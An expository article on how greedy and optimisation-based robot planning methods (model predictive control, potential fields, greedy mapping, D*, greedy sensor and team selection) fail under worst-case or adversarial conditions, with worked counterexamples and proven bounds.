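# How greedy and optimisation-based robot planning and control fail under adversarial conditions

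## Greedy and optimising robots, and what an adversary can change

A mobile robot must decide what to do next many times a second, commonly with either a greedy method or an optimisation-based controller. A greedy method takes whichever step looks best now, without considering how it affects later steps. An optimisation-based controller chooses each command by minimising a cost function subject to constraints, usually using a model to predict the robot's motion. Either can pass ordinary tests and then fail badly under conditions those tests seldom include, such as a slippery patch of floor, an awkwardly placed obstacle or a false sensor reading.

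To study such failures, engineers suppose that an adversary chooses the uncertain parts of a situation to make the robot perform as badly as possible. The adversary need not be a person, since weather or wear can fill the role. A counterexample is a specific situation in which a method violates a property its designers wanted, and one is enough to show that the property does not always hold.

### One robot from sensing to control

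*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Estimation software uses raw sensor data to work out where the robot is and what surrounds it. A planner then chooses a trajectory, and a controller commands the motors to follow it. These parts run at different speeds. In the book's example of a four-rotor drone, the flight controller corrects the motion about 200 times a second and the planner makes about 10 plans a second, but the three-dimensional map may update only twice a second. A drone flying at 10 metres a second can therefore travel five metres between map updates.

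A simpler machine is enough to fix the vocabulary: a cart rolling down a warehouse aisle towards a loading bay, with a wall beyond it. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, works through a cart of this kind. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, determines its motion. Here these are the position p and the velocity v. The *command* is what the controller sends to the motors, here an acceleration a. The model predicts the state a short time h later:

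p′ = p + hv + ½h²a, and v′ = v + ha.

The *cost* is the number that the controller minimises. Lee's version is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target, the squared speed and the squared acceleration. A *constraint* is a limit that no acceptable plan may cross, such as the motor's maximum acceleration or the cart's minimum clearance from the wall.

With *feedback*, a controller chooses each command from the latest measured state instead of computing all the commands at the start. This lets the cart correct for a *disturbance*, which is a difference between reality and the model's predictions or the sensor readings. In Lee's examples, a persistent load keeps pushing the real motion away from the predicted one, an error in the estimated velocity makes the controller underestimate the stopping distance, and a slow actuator makes each command take effect late. A controller is *robust*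 if every small disturbance within a stated bound causes only small harm.

An *equilibrium* is a state that the controlled robot stays in once it is there. The cart's designer wants one equilibrium, with the cart at rest in the loading bay.

The *value function* V gives the lowest cost achievable from each state. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the optimal cost function and starts from the equation that it satisfies, the Bellman equation. Without discounting of later costs, the equation reads

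V(x) = the minimum over commands u of [ g(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ],

where g is the immediate cost and f is the model. In words, the best total from here is the cheapest combination of one step's cost and the best total from wherever that step leads. A robot that knew V exactly could look one step ahead and still act optimally for ever. For most robots nobody can compute V, and the practical methods differ in what they put in its place.

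### The MPC loop, and greed as a horizon of one

Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, give the general form of an optimisation-based controller: at state x, choose the command u that minimises f(x, u) subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0, where f is now the cost and g collects the constraints. The best-known member of the family is model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of commands, applies the first and plans again. Chemical engineers took it up in the 1970s, when slow processes gave slow computers time to finish. Robots now run it tens or hundreds of times a second. The loop has four steps:

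1. Measure or estimate the current state x₀.
2. Find the commands u₀, u₁, and so on up to N steps ahead that minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + Φ(x_N), subject to the model and the constraints.
3. Apply u₀ and discard the rest.
4. Return to the first step.

The *horizon* N is the number of future steps the planner considers. The function ℓ is the cost of a single step, and the terminal cost Φ represents the cost of everything that happens after the horizon.

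When N is 1 and Φ is zero, the planner minimises only ℓ(x₀, u₀), which is the greedy method. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) similarly refers to "1-step greedy" and "multiple-step greedy" policies, and names MPC as one way to look several steps ahead. The greedy method does harm because it omits the value of what follows. By the Bellman equation, looking one step ahead is enough if the planner adds the right value.

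Lee gives a simple example of how greedy control fails. Take a system whose state x becomes ax + u at the next step, with a greater than 1, so x grows unless the command u counteracts it. With a horizon of one, the cost is ½qx² + ½ru², where q and r are positive weights. The present x is already fixed, so u = 0 minimises the cost. The controller measures x and optimises again at every step, but it always applies zero, and x keeps growing. With a = 1.2, x is about six times its starting size after ten steps. Adding a terminal cost of ½s(x′)² on the next state x′ changes the optimal command to u = −asx/(r + s), and the system settles exactly when s exceeds r(a − 1). Replanning at every step did not stabilise the system until the cost included the next state.

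### Two routes across a warehouse

Suppose the cart can reach the loading bay by two routes, each with two legs. The legs cost 1 and then 10 on the left route, and 3 each on the right. The greedy cart compares only the first legs, 1 and 3, and goes left, for a total cost of 11. A planner with a horizon of two compares the totals, 11 and 6, and goes right.

An adversary who controls the cost of the left route's second leg can raise it from 10 to 100 or to a million, and the greedy cart will still go left, because it ignores that cost when choosing a route. At 100, the cart's total cost is 101, about 17 times the 6 that was possible, and the adversary can make this ratio as large as it likes by raising the cost further.

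A planner with a longer horizon still misses whatever lies beyond it. If the steps on the left route carry penalties of 1, 1 and 100, and those on the right 3, 3 and 3, a planner with a two-step horizon compares totals of 2 and 6 and goes left. Lee's cart can fail in the same way. At 1 metre per second, with braking of at most 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.25 metres to stop. Under full braking it travels 0.16 metres in the first 0.2 seconds. If its horizon is only that long, then at 0.2 metres from the clearance limit the optimiser still finds a plan that meets every constraint, although no command can stop the cart before the limit. A standard fix is to require every plan to end in a state from which a known controller can continue safely, such as a standstill.

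Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, proves that a long look-ahead can also fail when the values placed at its end are wrong. The proof concerns a special setting in which an agent collects rewards, has A possible actions at each state, and observes before each move exactly what every possible sequence of its next ℓ moves would bring. The first move leads either down a single line of states or into a branching tree. Both are ℓ steps deep, and the rewards at the far end are out of view when the agent chooses.

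Merlis uses two kinds of reward. One is certain but small, worth A^(−ℓ/2). The other is random, worth 1 with probability A^(−ℓ) and 0 otherwise. Random rewards at the ends of the tree are valuable, because an agent at the root sees them all and can walk to one worth 1, which exists with a probability of at least 63%. At the end of the line, a random reward is almost worthless. A planner that computes its values backwards from the end, as standard procedures do, gives the random reward the same value in both places. Merlis puts whichever reward the planner values more at the end of the line and the other in the tree, so the planner always takes the line and collects less than a fraction A^(1−ℓ/2) of the best achievable reward. With two actions and 20 steps of look-ahead, that is less than 1/512. MPC would be optimal in each of these environments with better values, so the failure comes from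 how the planner computes them.

Optimising over every leg also depends on an accurate map. Suppose the map still gives the right route as 3 and 3, but a collapsed stack of boxes has raised its second leg to 50. The optimising cart compares 6 with 11, goes right and ends up with a total of 53. The greedy cart goes left and does better by luck, with a total of 11. If the optimising cart notices the boxes after the first leg and can turn round, feedback reduces its total to 17: 3 to get there, 3 to come back and 11 for the left route. That is still more than the greedy cart's total. Lee warns that repeated optimisation alone does not guarantee robustness, since the benefit depends on sensing, the quality of the predictions, computing time and how much force the robot has left to use.

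### What the adversary may choose

The adversary in the route example set a travel cost. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes how to test autonomous systems in simulation, where the adversary can change sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents, and conditions such as weather. For the cart and similar robots, the adversary's main choices are as follows.

| What the adversary sets | By bad luck | By attack |
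|---|---|---|
| Terrain | A wet patch reduces the wheels' grip | Someone spills oil where the cart must brake |
| Position of an object | A worker leaves a pallet in the aisle | Someone puts the pallet where the detour is longest |
| Sensor readings | A sonar misses its echo | A transmitter sends a false position signal |
| Which robots fail | One cart's battery dies | Someone disables the cart on which the others depend |
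| Errors of the model | The load is heavier than the model assumes | Someone corrupts the data that trained the model |

The last row matters most for robots that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from their actions.

Researchers often model attacks and chance disturbances in the same way. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) groups wind gusts and magnetic interference with spoofed sensor data in discussing robots that move in formation. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) considers a disturbance that may take any value in a bounded set. The controller knows the current state but not the next disturbance. The disturbance can represent plain uncertainty, or false data that an attacker injects into the control signal to drive the robot out of its permitted region. In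 both cases, the problem is to find how large the set must be before no controller can keep the robot in that region.

An attacker can study a robot to find a coincidence that makes it fail but rarely occurs by chance, then repeat it every day. Attackers can also tamper with parts of a robot that weather does not affect. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists attacks at every stage from perception to action, including hidden triggers planted in a trained model. An error at the sensing stage passes on to the plans and motions that depend on it.

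### Worst case and average case

Whether a robot's method is good depends on how its designer measures it. Suppose the left route's second leg now has a cost of 1 on 99 days out of 100 and 100 on the remaining day. The route's average total is then 2.99, about half the right route's 6, but its worst total is 101. The designer would send the cart left to get the lowest average, or right to get the best guarantee.

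LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, describes the choice as a game against nature, where L(u, θ) is the cost when the robot does u and nature does θ. Worst-case analysis picks the u that minimises the maximum of L over θ, as if nature knew the robot's action and chose θ to maximise the cost. Average-case analysis picks the u that minimises the expected value of L. This requires reliable probabilities for θ and assumes that nature does not adapt from one trial to the next, an assumption that an attacker breaks. Engineers make the same choice about physical disturbances. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that researchers treat gusts, currents and slippery surfaces either as random, and maximise the probability of success, or as bounded but unknown, and require success in the worst case.

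Ordinary testing estimates average performance. In the route example, 50 days of trials have a 60% chance of including no bad day, in which case the left route would look three times as good as the right.

*Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (LaValle, 2020) describes two problems with worst-case reasoning. The first is choosing the bound on error. A sonar's specification may suggest a limit, but the sensor occasionally detects no echo and reports an infinite distance. If the bound excludes such readings, the guarantee does not cover them, but including them may make the sensor appear useless. The second problem is excessive caution. Offered one euro in cash or a 1,000-euro cheque from a rich and reliable friend, a worst-case reasoner takes the euro because there is a small chance that the cheque will bounce.

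### Four ways to fail

A robot that does badly may do so in quite different ways, and a repair for one can bring on another.

In a *collision* the robot touches something it should have avoided. Replanning helps only while the robot still has room to act on the new plan. Lee's cart, moving at 1 metre a second with 0.15 metres left before its clearance limit, will cross that limit whatever plan it computes.

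*Instability* means that the state swings or drifts away from where it should settle. It can occur without any collision. Gammelli and colleagues note that an MPC controller can satisfy its constraints indefinitely and still fail to stabilise the system. For example, a cart could keep shuttling back and forth in front of the bay. Where the control law is discontinuous, the controller gives very different commands for neighbouring states, so even a tiny measurement error can cause instability.

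A robot *gets stuck* when it comes to rest, undamaged, at an equilibrium that is not its goal. Robots that follow a potential field, an artificial slope that leads down to the goal, can get stuck in a hollow behind an obstacle.

*Wasted distance or time* means that the robot arrives but uses far more of either than it needed to, as the greedy cart does on the left route. Engineers usually express the waste as the ratio of what the robot used to the least it could have used, which is 11/6 in the original example.

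A cart that halts at every doubtful sensor reading may never deliver a box, but it would score well on a test that counts only collisions because it avoids most of them.

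## Robots that always take the nearest or steepest step

A robot using a potential field moves as if the goal pulled on it and every obstacle pushed it away, heading in the direction of the combined force. This is equivalent to moving down the steepest slope of an artificial landscape, with the goal at the bottom and the obstacles as hills. The method is greedy because the robot follows the slope at its current position without checking where it leads.

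Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe a potential field method that ran on a real robot, CARMEL. The robot kept a grid map of cells 10 centimetres wide, each storing the level of confidence that it contained an obstacle. Each cell repelled the robot with a force proportional to that confidence and inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the robot. The target attracted the robot with a constant force.

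### Caught in a U-shaped wall

Suppose the goal lies straight ahead and attracts the robot with a force of 1, and a U-shaped wall stands between them with its open side facing the robot. At a distance of d metres, the back of the U repels the robot with a force of 0.25/d². At one metre the repulsion is 0.25, so the robot keeps going. At a quarter of a metre it would be 4, enough to drive the robot back. At half a metre the two forces are equal and the robot stops. The arms of the U hold it there, because if it drifts left, the left arm repels it more strongly than the right and pushes it back to the middle.

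The robot has reached a local minimum of the landscape. To get out, it must back up, which means first going uphill, and a robot that always descends will never do that. Koren and Borenstein's steering program checked for such traps and, when it detected one, called a separate global planner to find a new path from the available information. They had also tried simple escape rules but abandoned them because the resulting paths were likely to be poor.

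They found three more problems. A robot may turn away from a doorway, because the repulsion from the two doorposts adds up to a force pointing straight back from the gap. It may also swing from side to side along a wall, and it swings more severely in a narrow corridor. By their analysis, motion along a wall is stable only while

1 − NV(τ + T) > 0,

where V is the robot's speed, τ is the response time of the steering motor, T is the time between sensor updates, and N grows as the robot gets closer to the wall. A fast, heavy robot therefore starts to swing sooner. At 0.8 metres a second, CARMEL adjusted smoothly when a wide corridor suddenly narrowed, but in a narrow corridor the same change set off swings that ended in a collision. Koren and Borenstein had switched off the sensors and entered the walls into the map by hand, so sensor noise cannot explain the result. They abandoned potential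 fields altogether, and warned that simulations and slow robots hide the swinging.

### Why obstacles always leave extra equilibria

Better-designed forces can remove the local minimum, but they cannot remove every unwanted equilibrium. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, worked out what is achievable. On a flat floor with M separate obstacles, take any smooth potential that is highest along all the walls and has no flat stretches. Topology then fixes a count of its equilibria:

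minima − saddles + maxima = 1 − M.

A designer wants exactly one minimum, at the goal. Without obstacles, the goal can be the only equilibrium. With M obstacles and one minimum, the number of saddles must equal M plus the number of maxima, so there are at least M saddles. A similar count holds for any smooth field of directions that points away from the walls, so changing the formula for the forces cannot avoid the extra equilibria.

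A *saddle* is a point that is lowest along one direction and highest along another, like a mountain pass. If a round pillar replaces the U between the robot and the goal, the forces still cancel at a point in front of the pillar, and that point is a saddle. If the robot is a centimetre to the left of it, the pillar repels the robot further left, and it slides round the pillar to the goal. The robot comes to rest at the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line through the pillar and the goal, with the pillar between it and the goal. A line has no area, so a robot placed at random will almost never start there. A local minimum is more harmful because it traps robots that start anywhere in a whole region.

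Small random disturbances also free a robot from a saddle, though it moves slowly nearby. An adversary who can keep nudging the robot back onto the line leading into the saddle can hold it there. Safety filters can create unwanted equilibria too, some of which do trap the robot.

A *navigation function* is a potential whose only minimum is the goal. Its other equilibria are all saddles, and it has the same maximum value along every wall. Koditschek and Rimon constructed such functions for spaces with round obstacles and for any space that can be smoothly deformed into one of these. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) applies the idea in three dimensions.

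However, the shape of the obstacles matters. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) points out that the standard formula, used directly on other shapes, can leave a local minimum on the side of an obstacle opposite the goal. The simple force model suggests why. A robot that drifts sideways in front of a nearly flat wall meets almost no sideways repulsion, while the goal behind the wall still pulls it back towards the middle. An adversary may therefore be able to trap the robot with a long, flat pallet instead of a U-shaped obstacle.

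### Mapping by going to the nearest unvisited place

A navigation function encodes the shape of the whole free space, so the robot needs to know the obstacles beforehand. When it does not know them, researchers often model the terrain as a graph with V vertices, which represent places, and an edge wherever the robot can move directly from one to another. The robot learns a vertex's neighbours only when it arrives there.

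Koenig, Tovey and Halliburton's *Greedy Mapping of Terrain* studies Greedy Mapping, a rule under which a robot always takes the shortest known path to the closest unvisited place until none remains. The robot cannot get stuck, because every trip ends somewhere new, but it can waste moves. By comparison, a robot using depth-first search steps to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise backtracks, which takes at most 2(V − 1) moves for V places.

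Koenig and colleagues designed a graph to show the waste. It has a long corridor, called the stem, with many side branches. Each branch has two passages of equal length that meet at the far end, where they connect to one more place, called a leaf. A robot that has walked up one passage is one step from two unvisited places, the leaf and the nearest place in the other passage. If it chooses the passage, it walks back to the stem and leaves the leaf unvisited.

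The smallest version has 80 places. The stem is 27 moves long. Nine branches have length zero, which means their leaves hang directly off the stem, three have length 3 and one has length 12. One extra place lies beyond the far end of the stem. If every tie goes the wrong way, the robot travels as follows:

1. It walks the whole stem and round every branch, missing all 13 leaves, and ends at the extra place. This takes 70 moves.
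2. It walks back along the stem and visits the nine leaves that hang directly off it, in 45 moves.
3. It turns round and visits the leaves of the three branches of length 3, in 48 moves.
4. It walks the stem a fourth time to reach the last leaf, in 44 moves.

The total is 207 moves, while depth-first search would need at most 158. In the general version, the stem has length m^m and the branches come in m different lengths, so the robot walks the stem about m + 1 times. The number of places, V, grows in proportion to m^m, so m is roughly log V / log log V. The robot therefore makes on the order of V log V / log log V moves, while depth-first search needs only on the order of V.

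That factor grows very slowly. Koenig and colleagues calculated 2.9 moves per place on a graph of 778 places and 4.9 on a graph of about 31 billion.

There is also a limit on how bad Greedy Mapping can get. Tovey and Koenig (2003), in *Improved Analysis of Greedy Mapping*, proved that it never needs more than order V ln V moves, whatever the type or range of the sensor. Pritchard, in *Nearest Neighbor Network Traversal*, gives a short argument for the basic rule. Let C be the length of the best possible route through all the places, and cut that route into pieces shorter than j moves. A robot that sets off on a trip of j or more moves must have finished the piece it is leaving, since any unvisited place in that piece would have been closer. At most one such trip can therefore start from each piece, so there are at most C/j such trips. Summing over all j gives at most C(1 + ln(V − 1)) moves.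 For 1,000 places, that is at most about 15,800 moves, compared with the obvious limit of a million, from 1,000 trips of up to 1,000 moves each.

Pritchard also constructed ring-shaped graphs on which the robot circles repeatedly and needs about ½V log₂V moves, so the order of the upper bound cannot be improved.

The greedy rule compares better with other strategies if edges can disappear during the journey. Pritchard proved that an adversary who deletes edges can force any strategy to take at least V(V − 1)/2 steps on a graph with V vertices. Going to the nearest unvisited vertex takes at most a constant multiple of that number, while depth-first search that restarts whenever its way back has been deleted can need on the order of V³ steps.

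### Exploration when corridors differ in length

Depth-first search loses its guarantee when edges have different lengths, since it may send the robot down a very long corridor that a better route would avoid. Researchers then compare methods by their *competitive ratio*, which is the distance the robot travels divided by the shortest distance needed to complete the task with a full map, in the worst case. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (Hahn and Xefteris, 2023) reports that the nearest-unvisited rule has a ratio of order log V, and that nobody then knew a method with a better ratio for general graphs.

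That changed in November 2026, when *Sublogarithmic Online Graph Exploration* (2026) gave a method with a ratio of order log V / log log V, the first improvement in order since 1977. So the greedy rule is not the best possible here either, though the known advantage is again only a factor of log log V. *A lower bound of 4 for online graph exploration* (2026) proves that no deterministic method can guarantee a ratio below 4. *A Sublogarithmic Competitive Algorithm for Online Graph Exploration* (2026) also improves on the old logarithmic ratio, and states that whether a deterministic method can achieve any constant ratio remains open.

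### Assuming that unknown ground is free

Dynamic A*, or D*, solves the different problem of reaching a known goal across unknown terrain. The robot assumes that terrain is clear unless it has seen an obstacle there, and follows the shortest path to the goal on that assumption. When it finds its path blocked, it replans from its current position. Mudgal, Tovey and Koenig (2004), in *Analysis of Greedy Robot-Navigation Methods*, report that a vehicle using D* drove 1,410 metres across unknown ground with trees, rocks and slag heaps, and that engineers were building the method into Mars rover prototypes.

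Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003), in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain*, proved that in the worst case Greedy Mapping and D* are both worse than optimal by a factor of at least order log V / log log V. Mudgal, Tovey and colleagues (2005), in *Bounds on the Travel Cost of a Mars Rover Prototype Search Heuristic*, gave a nearly matching upper bound for D* on grids of order V log V moves, and a bound of order V log² V on arbitrary graphs.

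These bounds compare the distance travelled with the size of the terrain. D* can do far worse when that distance is compared with the shortest open route. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, analyse the same replanning rule for a traveller in a street grid where up to k street segments are blocked. The traveller learns that a segment is blocked only when they reach one of its ends.

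In the counterexample, the goal is three segments east of the start. After one segment, the traveller finds the streets east and south blocked, and goes one street north to get round. The street east is blocked there too, so the traveller goes north again. This keeps happening because, at every corner, trying one more street north looks two segments shorter than turning back and going round to the south. The traveller gets through after k blockages, having covered 2k + 1 segments, although the southern route from the start was only 5 segments long. With 50 blockages, the traveller covers 101 segments, about 20 times the shortest route.

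On general graphs the ratio for this rule can grow exponentially with k, while another strategy keeps it to 2k + 1. For grids without holes and with segments of equal length, Chernyshev and colleagues modify the rule to reduce the ratio to order √k. The traveller searches only within a square around the start, exploring the edge of each cluster of blockages in the way. If the square contains no route to the goal, the traveller returns to the start and doubles the square's size. This prevents the traveller from going far in one direction before trying a short route in another. They also prove that no deterministic strategy can achieve a better order on such grids.

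### Finding one's position by the nearest clue

A robot may also have a correct map but not know its position on it. Greedy Localization keeps a list of the positions that fit everything the robot has observed, and sends the robot to the closest place where an observation is certain to shorten that list. Mudgal and colleagues proved that on a grid this method takes at most V + 2V ln V moves.

Tovey and Koenig (2010), in *Localization*, constructed terrains in which Greedy Localization travels at least order V/log² V times the minimum distance. The robot keeps going to nearby places that rule out a few possible positions instead of a slightly more distant place that would rule out far more. The greedy route is still not much longer than the size of the terrain, but the ratio is large because one well-chosen observation would have identified the robot's position after very few moves. Tovey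 and Koenig also proved that, even with a map, finding a route within a logarithmic factor of the minimum is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### An adversary that simulates the robot

Some of the waste is unavoidable for any robot that does not know the terrain. A deterministic robot always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so an adversary with a copy of its program can run it in advance, see where the robot will go and put obstacles there.

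The simplest case has k + 1 separate roads of equal length from start to goal. The adversary runs the robot's program to find which k roads it will try first, and blocks each one just before the goal. The robot goes out and back k times before it takes the open road, so it travels almost 2k + 1 times the necessary distance. This applies to careful planners as much as to greedy ones.

Blum and Chalasani, in *An On-Line Algorithm for Improving Performance in Navigation*, extend the argument to a robot that makes k trips between the same two ends and can learn from each. The target is a long wall at distance n, and the robot detects obstacles only by touching them. The adversary proceeds in three steps:

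1. It fills the plane with bricks 1 unit wide and h units high, where h is at least √n, staggered like the bricks in a house wall.
2. It runs the robot's program for k trips and records which bricks the robot touches.
3. It removes all the others. The robot never touched those bricks, so it makes exactly the same journeys without them.

On each of its k trips, the robot hits a brick in each of the n columns and has to go h/2 up or down to get around it, so its total distance R is at least nkh/2.

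A much shorter path exists in the finished scene. Let M be the number of bricks left. Because of the staggering, touching many bricks takes a lot of travel, and M is at most 8R/h. Now draw horizontal lines h apart. No brick crosses two of them, so within about √M lines of the start there is one that meets at most √M bricks. Going up to that line costs at most h√M, the detours round its bricks cost at most another h√M, and the straight part costs n. The whole path is no longer than 3h√M. Comparing k such trips with R gives a competitive ratio of at least

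(1/12)√(n/k).

For a single trip with n = 10,000, the robot travels at least eight times the necessary distance. Blum and Chalasani also give an algorithm that matches the order of this bound. Their robot searches widely on the first trip and then reuses the best path it found, so the average distance per trip falls as it makes more trips.

Randomness weakens the adversary, who has to place the obstacles without knowing which route the robot will take. The known gain is modest. *Optimal Exploration of Terrains with Obstacles* (Czyzowicz, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2010) cites a randomised method for a single trip with a ratio of order n^(4/9) log n, while no deterministic method can do better than order n^(1/2).

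### Which greedy failures are mild

Greedy Mapping, D* and Greedy Localization fail mildly because their robots keep making progress that cannot be undone. On each trip the robot visits a new place, discovers a blocked cell or rules out a possible position, and there are finitely many of each. The robot therefore finishes, and the logarithmic bounds limit how long that takes. A robot in a pure potential field keeps no record of progress. Once it has stopped inside a U-shaped obstacle, the forces on it do not change, so it never reaches the goal unless something outside the method intervenes.

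Whether a mild failure is tolerable depends on the robot's mission and how much charge it has. The traveller who covers 101 segments instead of 5 has seen only a small part of the grid, which would be acceptable in a mapping mission. But a rover with enough charge for 20 segments would run out before reaching its destination.

### Nearest-frontier exploration in 2025 and 2026

Exploring robots commonly use a form of Greedy Mapping that sends them to the nearest *frontier*, the boundary between mapped free space and unknown ground. Brian Yamauchi introduced the idea, and *Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for later methods. Many recent systems no longer choose by distance alone. *SSR-ZSON* (2025) criticises the distance-first rule for often ending in local optima, and *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and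 Rescue* (2026) uses it only as a baseline for a four-legged rescue robot. *Next-best-view* planners, which *WildOS* (2026) reviews, sample viewpoints and choose the one that should reveal the most unknown space.

Distance usually survives as one term in a score. *SAFARI* (2026), a system for inspecting hazardous sites, ranks each frontier by

s = (1 − α)G − αD,

where G measures how much remains to be observed around the frontier, D is its distance from the robot and α sets the balance. With α = 1, the robot simply goes to the nearest frontier.

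Most such scores are still greedy by the definition in Adeleye (2023), *Robotic Exploration for Mapping*, which covers any rule that maximises the expected benefit of the next move minus its cost. The V ln V guarantee does not cover them, because its proof depends on the robot always choosing the closest target. For example, a robot that always picks the largest frontier might explore a 100-metre corridor with a chain of five rooms at each end. Suppose the frontiers have sizes 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 at the left end and 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 at the right, and each becomes visible only after the robot has explored the one before it in the chain. The robot then crosses the corridor nine times, while one that always picked the nearest frontier would cross it once.

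*Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) compares four ways of choosing a frontier, including taking the nearest or the largest, and uses a weighted score to set the robot's goals. If the robot moves less than 0.3 metres in 45 seconds, the system treats it as stuck and starts a recovery routine or picks another target. After four or five failed attempts in a row, the system clears its list of visited frontiers.

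## Greedy choice of sensors and robots in a team

Greedy methods can also be used to choose sets. A designer who can afford ten sensors may have to choose among 100 places to put them, or a team of drones may have to decide which drone watches which area. Checking every possibility takes too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten places from 100. The greedy method builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that improves the set most.

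Let f(S) be the value of a set S, such as the number of different targets that its robots can see. The function f is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers the value. It is *submodular* if an item never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B), whenever B contains A but not x.

For example, a drone that sees five targets adds five to the team's count if it is the first drone, but only two if the other drones already see three of them. The area a team covers is submodular for the same reason.

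### Why greedy choice reaches 63% when nothing fails

*Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (Orlin, Schulz and Udwani, 2015) repeats a short proof from the 1970s that greedy choice does well on monotone submodular functions. In the proof, OPT is the value of the best set of k items, and v is the value of the greedy set so far.

1. Adding all k items of the best set to the greedy set would raise its value to at least OPT, a gain of at least OPT − v.
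2. By submodularity, the gains from adding those items separately sum to at least as much. At least one of them therefore gains (OPT − v)/k or more.
3. The greedy method picks an item at least as good as that one, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.

After k picks, the gap between the greedy set's value and the optimal value, OPT, is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times OPT, which is less than OPT/e. The greedy set therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal value. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

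The guarantee drops to one half when each robot has its own list of possible trajectories and can follow only one. Suppose one robot can watch either target 1 or target 2, and another can watch only target 1. If the first robot breaks the tie by choosing target 1, the team watches one target instead of two.

### One removal is enough to ruin the choice

An adversary may remove robots after the team has made its choice. *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem as a two-move game. The designer picks a set S of k items, and the adversary, who sees S, removes the r items whose loss does the most harm. The designer tries to maximise the value of the remaining items.

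Suppose a planner picks two robots and an adversary then removes one. Robot a covers targets 1 to 10, robot b covers targets 1 to 9, and robot c covers only target 11. The greedy method picks a first. It then picks c, because c adds one target and b would add none.

| Pair | Targets covered | Targets left after the worst removal |
|---|---|---|
| a and c (greedy) | 11 | 1 |
| a and b | 10 | 9 |
| b and c | 10 | 1 |

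If a covers n targets, b covers all but one of them, and c covers one other target, the greedy choice is a and c, which together cover the most targets. If the adversary then removes a, only 1 target is still covered, whereas choosing a and b would have kept n − 1. Wasted travel for exploring robots has logarithmic limits, but no similar limit applies to the loss here.

Orlin and colleagues point out that greedily adding one item at a time can also be arbitrarily bad when each item is chosen for the value that would remain after the worst removal. In the example, the adversary can remove any robot that is chosen alone, leaving a value of zero, so all three robots tie for the first pick. If the method picks c first, no second pick can guarantee more than one target after the removal.

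### Bait first, then greedy

Tzoumas and colleagues proposed a different repair, which works for any number of removals:

1. Rank all the items by their value on their own and take the top r as *bait*.
2. Choose the other k − r items greedily from the rest, measuring each gain as if the bait were absent.
3. Use both groups together.

In the example, a is the bait. The second step ignores a, so b is worth 9 and c is worth 1. The method therefore picks b, and the team keeps 9 targets in the worst case. The second step has to ignore the bait because, if it counted the targets that a already covers, b would again be worth nothing and the method would pick c.

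The method works because the adversary has only two options. If it removes exactly the bait, the second group remains. The method chose that group greedily from the items outside the bait, so the group is worth at least 63% of the best choice of k − r items from there. That best choice is worth at least as much as the best possible outcome of the whole game, because it is made knowing which r items are gone. If the adversary instead removes some of the second group, an equal number of bait items survive. Each is worth at least as much on its own as any item it replaces, but the surviving items may overlap in what they contribute.

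*Curvature* measures how bad that overlap can be. If V is the set of all available items, the curvature is

κ = 1 − the minimum over items x of [f(V) − f(V without x)] / f(x).

The fraction is the share of an item's value that remains when every other item is present. If no items overlap, κ is 0. If some item adds nothing to the others, κ is 1, as in the example, where b adds nothing to a and c. Tzoumas and colleagues proved that the bait method keeps at least this fraction of the best possible worst-case value:

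max(1 − κ, 1/(r + 1)) × (1 − e^(−κ))/κ.

When the items do not overlap (κ = 0), the method is optimal. When κ = 0.5, it keeps at least 39% of the optimal value, however many items the adversary removes. When κ = 1 and the adversary removes one item, it keeps at least 32%. In the example, this guarantees three targets, but the method actually keeps nine.

The method can do much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Tzoumas and colleagues tested it on small random problems with seven picks and one to six removals, and found the exact optimum by brute force. The method came close to 98% of the optimum, and did worse as the number of removals grew. The curvature was above 0.9 in every problem, so with six removals the bound guarantees only about 9% of the optimum.

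### Better guarantees for few removals

For a single removal, Orlin and colleagues had already analysed the same rule, which takes the most valuable item first and then chooses the others as if it were absent. They proved that the rule keeps at least 38.7% of the optimum when k is large, and gave an example where it does no better. Another rule guarantees about 55% by ignoring the first pick only until the rest of the set can largely make up for its loss, then doing the same for the second pick. Adding items in groups of m brings the guarantee close to 63%, but the number of sets to evaluate grows as n^(m+1) for n available items.

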